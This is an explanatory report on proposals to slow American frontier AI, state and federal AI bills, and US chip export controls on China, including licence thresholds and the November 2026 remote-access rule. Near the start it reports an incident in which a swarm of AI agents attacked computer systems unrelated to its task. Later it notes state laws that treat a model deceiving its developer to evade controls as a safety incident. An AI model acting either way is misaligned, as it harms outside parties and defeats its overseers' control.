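# Limits on frontier AI, chip export controls and the balance of power between the United States and China

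## What is being limited, and what counts as an advantage

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. In the autumn of 2026, several heads of the American companies asked for slower progress for safety reasons, and others answered that China would use the time to catch up.

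In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI models had begun to help build better AI models, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed publicly, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

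The next day, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). Supporters of a slowdown respond by pointing to the US advantage in chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real edge is having about nine times China's AI compute (the processing power used to train, test and run models), and that a few months of research matter much less. Beijing accepts neither side's framing. A Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

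Much of the disagreement arises because people have different restrictions in mind, and different things that a country might lose by adopting them.

### Training a model and running it

A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights and feeds in text split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This stage, pretraining, runs over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training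 program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which designs are worth a full training run, and these also take compute.

Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a new calculation using the weights.

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token and running the model takes about 2N, where N is the number of weights used to process each token. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, as many as generating 3D tokens. If D is 10 trillion, a hundred million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would use as much compute in 30 days as all of pretraining. Training happens once per model, but the compute needed to run the model grows with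 every user and every task.

Much the same chips can be used to develop AI models and to run them, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide it between building its next model and serving its current one. The division blurs when a lab uses its own model for research, for example by running thousands of copies as programmers, because it is then running AI in order to develop it.

### Four kinds of restriction

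A capability ceiling forbids models above some level, however long a developer takes to reach it. The plainest example is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed it among three AI proposals in Congress, none of which senators expected to advance. A pause sets the ceiling at today's level for as long as the pause lasts. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a temporary pause as the simplest option open to the US government, a stopgap until better rules are ready. Any ceiling that allows some further progress also needs a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game, so the same proposal recommends private tests alongside public ones.

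Pacing means developing frontier AI below full speed, without stopping, while existing models stay in use. Unlike a ceiling, it doesn't limit how capable models may eventually become. Anthropic, for example, has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentary on Amodei's second essay. The company has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which a new model may not help to build more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The term *capability limit* covers both ceilings and pacing, since both restrict what developers may build or how soon.

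Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three ways to pace AI development. Input limits put fewer resources into development, safety gates require a developer to clear them before going on, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Under the input limit that Lifland and colleagues describe, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and another 25% for safety work that it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. Their waiting period is also much longer than Anthropic's, since a company could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after the model finished training.

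Leicht also warns against equating pacing with safety law. Someone can want strict safety tests with no limit on speed, or oppose nearly all safety rules but want slower progress so that the people who defend computer networks have time to react.

Other rules restrict who can use a model, but not what developers can build. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a requirement does not by itself stop the developer from building the model or using it in-house. This matters because recursive self-improvement happens through in-house use.

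US chip export controls are the working example of a limit on what a rival can buy. They restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but they do not cap what an American lab may build. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the policy, dates the first sweeping set to October 2022. The future of the controls is undecided, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining over them with Beijing and enforcing them robustly.

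Limits on American frontier AI and chip export controls are easy to confuse, partly because both can restrict compute. Leicht's input limits restrict how much American labs get, and the chip controls restrict how much Chinese labs get. A person can favour either or both. Amodei (2026) favours both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for a slower American frontier and talks with China while the export controls stay in place. Trump's objection that the United States would give up its edge applies to the slower frontier, not to the controls.

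### Three meanings of advantage

"Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't define winning. The Cairo Review similarly complains that the chip controls rested on the assumption that the first country to reach human-level general AI would gain "unspecified advantages". Winning could mean at least three things.

One advantage is having the best model first. A country's lead is the number of months its best models are ahead of the other's. A lead matters most if something decisive can happen during that time, for instance if the leading country can use its model to find holes in its rival's networks before the rival has a model that can find and close them.

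Another advantage is being able to run more AI. This is measured by the compute ratio, total American AI compute divided by total Chinese AI compute, which Parrack puts at about nine. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more of the research, a country with more compute can increasingly use it to make faster progress.

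The last is turning AI into military or economic power, which no single number measures. It depends on whether factories, hospitals, ministries and armies use the models, and whether they have the machines, data and trained people to do so.

A made-up case shows how a country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Country A finishes a model in January and country B finishes an equally good one in July. A owns one million chips, B owns three million, and each chip can run ten copies of the model. A has the best model in the world for six months, but in July B can run 30 million copies to A's 10 million. Now suppose B's companies keep their records on paper and its regulators forbid most commercial uses, while A's companies have spent the six months reorganizing their offices around the model. A may still get more economic output than B, even with fewer copies.

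Each restriction affects these advantages differently. Reserving a minimum share of compute for outside customers delays the next model, which shortens a lead, but it increases how much AI the economy uses. A ban on release does nearly the opposite, because the lab keeps its best model but the rest of the economy can't use it. Chip controls affect volume directly, and affect timing only by changing volume. When someone claims that a rule would "hand China the lead", it helps to ask which advantage they mean, because the same rule can cause the United States to lose one and gain another.

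### What American law required in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute set binding safety standards for the companies that build frontier models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federal safety limits consisted of voluntary promises. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many allied organisations complained that the companies' recent transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary" and asked for standards that the government would set and enforce (ARI, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed later that month, is also voluntary, though the administration has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

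The binding duties came from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the California and New York measures while they were still bills. They would require a large developer to publish how it assesses and reduces risk and how it secures its models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or property damage would come from a single incident. Both laws also treat a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a safety incident. These duties are mainly to disclose, and they do not limit capability or speed.

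Three proposals in Congress would go further. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much else they would restrict.

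The FRONTIER Act restricts the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original bill in July to create a national system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The version now under discussion is a revision by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The bill would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for models to meet beforehand.

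Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would set up full licensing, including the pre-release approval described earlier. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the practical change might be smaller than one might expect from the word "licensing". In Leicht's terms the act is a safety gate, since a company that can pass the tests quickly may advance quickly.

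Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of AI development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. It is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. A rule that covered only release would miss internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used for development, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

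The draft also includes a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls this "targeted emergency authority." It would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the limits on speed are among the delayed measures, a bill signed in January 2027 would not bring them into force until July 2028.

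## How US chip controls on China work

Congress was still debating speed limits for American labs in December 2026, but the chip controls had been in force for four years. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. For the most part, they require exporters to get a licence before selling to China rather than banning sales outright, and BIS decides how readily to grant one. The government can therefore change the policy by changing the threshold at which a chip needs a licence or how it treats applications. Since 2022 it has done both, sometimes to tighten the controls and sometimes to loosen them.

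### Which chips need a licence

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication cancels that out. A chip that manages 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 either way. If a chip's scores differ between number lengths, the highest counts.

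If BIS limited only TPP, a company could easily get around the rule by selling many small chips, each just under the limit, for the buyer to wire together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres and can be high even for a small chip with a modest TPP.

Since November 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of chips in the lower band can sometimes notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

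For example, Nvidia rates its H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the H200 needs a licence on this test alone. Its processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19, also far above the density limit.

Nvidia built another chip, the H20, to stay under the thresholds. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put it in the lower band. The table compares both chips with the newer B200, using Nvidia's published specifications.

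| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 thresholds, but BIS demanded a licence by letter in April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 19 | 4,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

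The H20 does less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic but has more than four-fifths of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read from memory. That makes it much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. If a model has 50 billion one-byte weights, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes per second can go through them 80 times a second, while a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can do so only 20 times, however fast its arithmetic. The 2023 thresholds did not limit a finished chip's memory bandwidth, so the H20 could have this much without exceeding them.

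### Applying for a licence

The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, in what quantity, to whom and for what use. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. The decision depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for the item. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer and the use, and may attach conditions.

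Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the company is located or takes delivery. This requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed it on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters had some reason to be unsure of it, because BIS had stopped enforcing a later set of rules in May 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the pause never covered the 2023 requirement.

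US rules also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, uses American equipment throughout its plants. US export rules therefore cover an Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, as well as an AI chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC.

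The second case is harder to police because a manufacturer may not know what a customer's design is for. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise. One way to do that is to show that the chip has few enough transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a limit of 35 billion for a finished package exported in 2027, rising to 40 billion from 2029, if the package contains no high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, has 80 billion.

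### Why memory and equipment matter as much

China can use an imported chipmaking machine to add chips to its stock for years. Suppose a Chinese plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H200's, so if half of them work, the plant makes about 300,000 usable processors a month. If the United States blocked finished chips but not equipment, it would give China a reason to build such plants while still selling it the machines to do so.

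The equipment controls target the hardest steps in chipmaking. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer, and other machines deposit, etch and inspect layers of material a few atoms thick. American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the market for these machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. Without them, Chinese plants have to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

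High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a separate bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, so data travels only a short distance. The H200 has six stacks, so the plant in the example would need 1.8 million stacks a month. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. A processor without HBM can still do the arithmetic, but it spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive. A shortage of HBM can therefore limit China's output of AI chips even if its plants make enough processors.

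### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered finished chips, equipment for advanced plants, and help from Americans working at those plants. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the controls as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

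The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of its best chips but had slower links. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by dropping the link-speed test and adding one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia responded to the new rule with the H20.

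On 2 December 2024 the administration added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and claimed wider authority over equipment made abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Countries with similar controls, such as the Netherlands and Japan, were exempt from much of that wider authority. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence for even ordinary American goods. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the purpose was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing.

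The Biden administration took its last big step, the AI diffusion rule, in its final week in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies, caps for most other countries and continued refusal for those under an arms embargo. It was meant to stop chips reaching China through third countries while letting trusted buyers build large data centres. Exporters would have had to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025).

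Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, saying it was too bureaucratic and would hold back American companies. The repeal took another year and a half. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned clients that the rule had still not been repealed and that nothing prevented this or a later administration from enforcing it.

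### Sales to China under Trump

Policy on direct sales changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped sales. In July the government promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that its developers would stay dependent on American technology. He was willing to accept a smaller American lead to keep China as a customer, whereas Sullivan had wanted to keep China as far behind as possible.

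The United States also began to bargain with China over the controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which made it harder to get round a listing by setting up a subsidiary. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce that autumn, BIS (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026. A second suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026).

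In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January 2026. It moves a chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

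The Federal Register text sets further conditions for the applicant. The exports must not leave American customers short of chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred party uses the chips over a network. Each shipment must pass through the United States for testing, which lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States. If Americans have received a million H200s, the seller may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The limit rises only while American customers keep buying the same chip, so it should tighten automatically as they move to newer ones.

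### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules concern who receives a chip, and they did little to restrict who uses it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now suspected of passing chips on to China, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

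By August BIS was mapping these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the review with Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. On 16 November BIS announced a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect when it was published three days later. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips abroad to train advanced models. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", the administration's official name for AI.)

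The rule restricts the supply of chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 countries that includes China. The location of the data centre makes no difference, so a Norwegian operator with a Chinese tenant is treated the same as a Malaysian one. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule restricts rentals without banning them.

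"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system.

The licence requirement also applies when the use of a chip changes later. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 5,000 B200s to serve local banks and two years afterwards wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab. Those 1,000 chips come to 36 million TPP, three times the threshold, so the operator needs a licence before renting them out. Morrison Foerster point out that this holds even for a later owner who had no part in the original export. Building the American chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, although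 many other foreign-made goods are exempt if their share of American content is small.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will go elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower standing in US export controls.

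Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but in the Bureau of Industry and Security text the period applies to existing data-centre services. New shipments needed a licence from 19 November, with a 30-day allowance for some already in transit.

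There are two main exemptions. The first lets companies with American headquarters send chips to their own sites in the five countries without the new country licence, provided the shipments are reported. The remote-access requirement still applies if they rent those chips to Chinese customers. The second exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

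The rest of the rule repeals the diffusion rule and leaves manufacturers such as TSMC with fewer ways to accept orders from chip designers in restricted countries.

### What the rule leaves open

In principle, the largest gap is inside the United States. In export law, a "transfer" takes place within a foreign country, so Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a re-export or a transfer, and the new requirement does not apply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, observes that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

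Data centres in the United States are a minor source of China's remote access to American AI chips for now. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that they provide about 13% of it. ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The centre expects the company to be renting the equivalent of some 60,000 Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a minority stake. Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can monitor data centres at home more easily. That preference may weaken if licences abroad become hard to get.

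The recommender exemption will be difficult to enforce because the same chip can rank videos and train language models, and ByteDance does both. To tell the two apart, a data-centre operator would have to know what its customer is running. Cloud companies often avoid finding this out, and customers prefer to keep it private.

A Chinese company could also stay under the threshold by renting 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites, since each site would fall below 12 million TPP. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because joining the sites into a single system would probably make them "linked" and bring the total over the limit. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can serve different users. The rule may therefore limit Chinese training more than Chinese use, although BIS wants to restrict both.

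How strictly BIS will apply case-by-case review is also unknown, and the Commerce Department, which is in charge of the rule, may not have wanted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Normally BIS drafts such rules and other agencies comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot, took the wording as proof that Commerce had resisted publication "to the bitter end". As an interim final rule, it is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

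### Bills before Congress

Three bills on these subjects were pending at the start of December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would amend the 2018 export control statute so that BIS could regulate remote access as well as the movement of chips. BIS could then write rules for Chinese customers of data centres in the United States, which the November rule can't cover. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it had not become law by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

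The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, addresses chips that go missing after a lawful sale. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. A Chinese user could still access a chip remotely even if its location is known, so the bill would complement RASA without replacing it.

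The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to align their restrictions on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they refused, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' machines. Nanos and colleagues also count the act as future legislation. Any of the three bills that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the outgoing Congress and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

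## The case that limits on American AI help China

Unlike the chip controls, a ceiling or speed limit on frontier AI would hold back American labs. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent object that the United States would lose its edge. Even someone who thinks frontier AI is very dangerous can share this objection if they believe the worst outcome is for China to have the best AI.

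### What opponents of a slowdown say

Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could add guardrails, but Superville and Tang report that he named none and blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also argued that winning would help with the risks. Soon afterwards he attacked a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

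Johnson was more specific about China. He told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he warned of "serious national security implications for every American family", but in the same conversation he said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, likewise told the AI leaders that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

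This combination is odd because if slower progress in American frontier AI helps China, it helps just as much when companies slow down voluntarily. The best defence of Johnson's distinction is probably that a company can drop a voluntary limit as soon as China catches up, while Congress might take months to repeal a law.

Bessent has used the strongest language. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He has since become more open to working with Beijing, though not to going slower. In October he said that AI labs must own their risks and that Washington would propose a joint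 warning system for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Among commentators, Leavy (2026) makes the case most directly, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He sees two ways to win. One is to publish the open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone may download) that the rest of the world builds on. The other is to reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because it would slow frontier development and require every model to have an owner who could withdraw it, which is impossible once the weights are public.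 He adds that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. The requirement that models be withdrawable is Leavy's inference. The three steps Amodei sets out are independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with other governments, and none of them bans open weights.

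The argument is older than the September debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". It also describes an advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the newly inaugurated Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Both men had money in the industry that regulation would have slowed, which is a reason to check their premises but doesn't make them wrong.

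### Why a small delay might matter so much

The strongest form of the case has four premises: the American lead is short, China will not slow down, a lost lead is hard to regain, and the leader sets the terms for everyone else. If all four are true, a slowdown would give up a lead that the United States could not easily regain, and Chinese labs might then undo the safety it gained.

Even people who want a slowdown concede that the American lead over China is short, only months by most estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks of superintelligent AI very small, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

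Beijing also did not offer to slow down when it responded to Amodei's essay. The Foreign Ministry called in general terms for all parties to work together, while the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China would have an incentive to keep going if the United States slowed down, because each month of Chinese work would then narrow the gap instead of only keeping it from growing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, hopes that Chinese researchers will see the same dangers and agree to slow down together. They may, but opponents argue that if only American labs were limited, the United States would start to lose its lead before anyone found out whether China would slow down too.

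The claim that a lost lead is hard to regain rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build the next one faster. Suppose successive generations take six, four, three and two months, and China follows the same schedule six months behind. At the start, the United States has just finished one generation and China is still working on it, so the gap is one generation. Fifteen months later, the United States has finished four more generations and China has finished only one of those four. The lead is still six months, but it now amounts to three generations. If China were ahead, the United States would face the same widening gap.

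An Anthropic policy paper about the United States and China in 2028 argues that democracies that lead in AI "can shape the rules and norms" for it. In a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He fears that Chinese labs might lose control of their AI and that, if they didn't, China could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

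Amodei, whose plan these critics attack, shares most of their premises. In Bauschard's summary, he holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because China would pull ahead if they slowed by more. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who say that both American camps want to preserve US dominance. Leaving aside the motives they allege, the experts have a point. Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, and much of their disagreement is about how much it can slow down before it falls behind.

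### How quickly a slowdown would use up the lead

A simple model makes that question exact. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

Let L be the American lead in months of full-speed progress. Let s be the American pace as a share of full speed, and f the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work. Assume that China advances as fast as the United States when American labs run at full speed. If the United States slows to s, the copied part of China's progress slows with it, so China's pace falls from 1 to (1 − f) + fs. China then gains on the United States each month by its own pace minus s, which works out at (1 − f)(1 − s). The lead therefore lasts

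L / ((1 − f)(1 − s)) months.

If American labs slowed to half speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months if China copied nothing and 24 months if half of China's progress depended on copying. Lifland and colleagues account for copying because slower American labs would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil (that is, to use as a source of outputs for training their own models).

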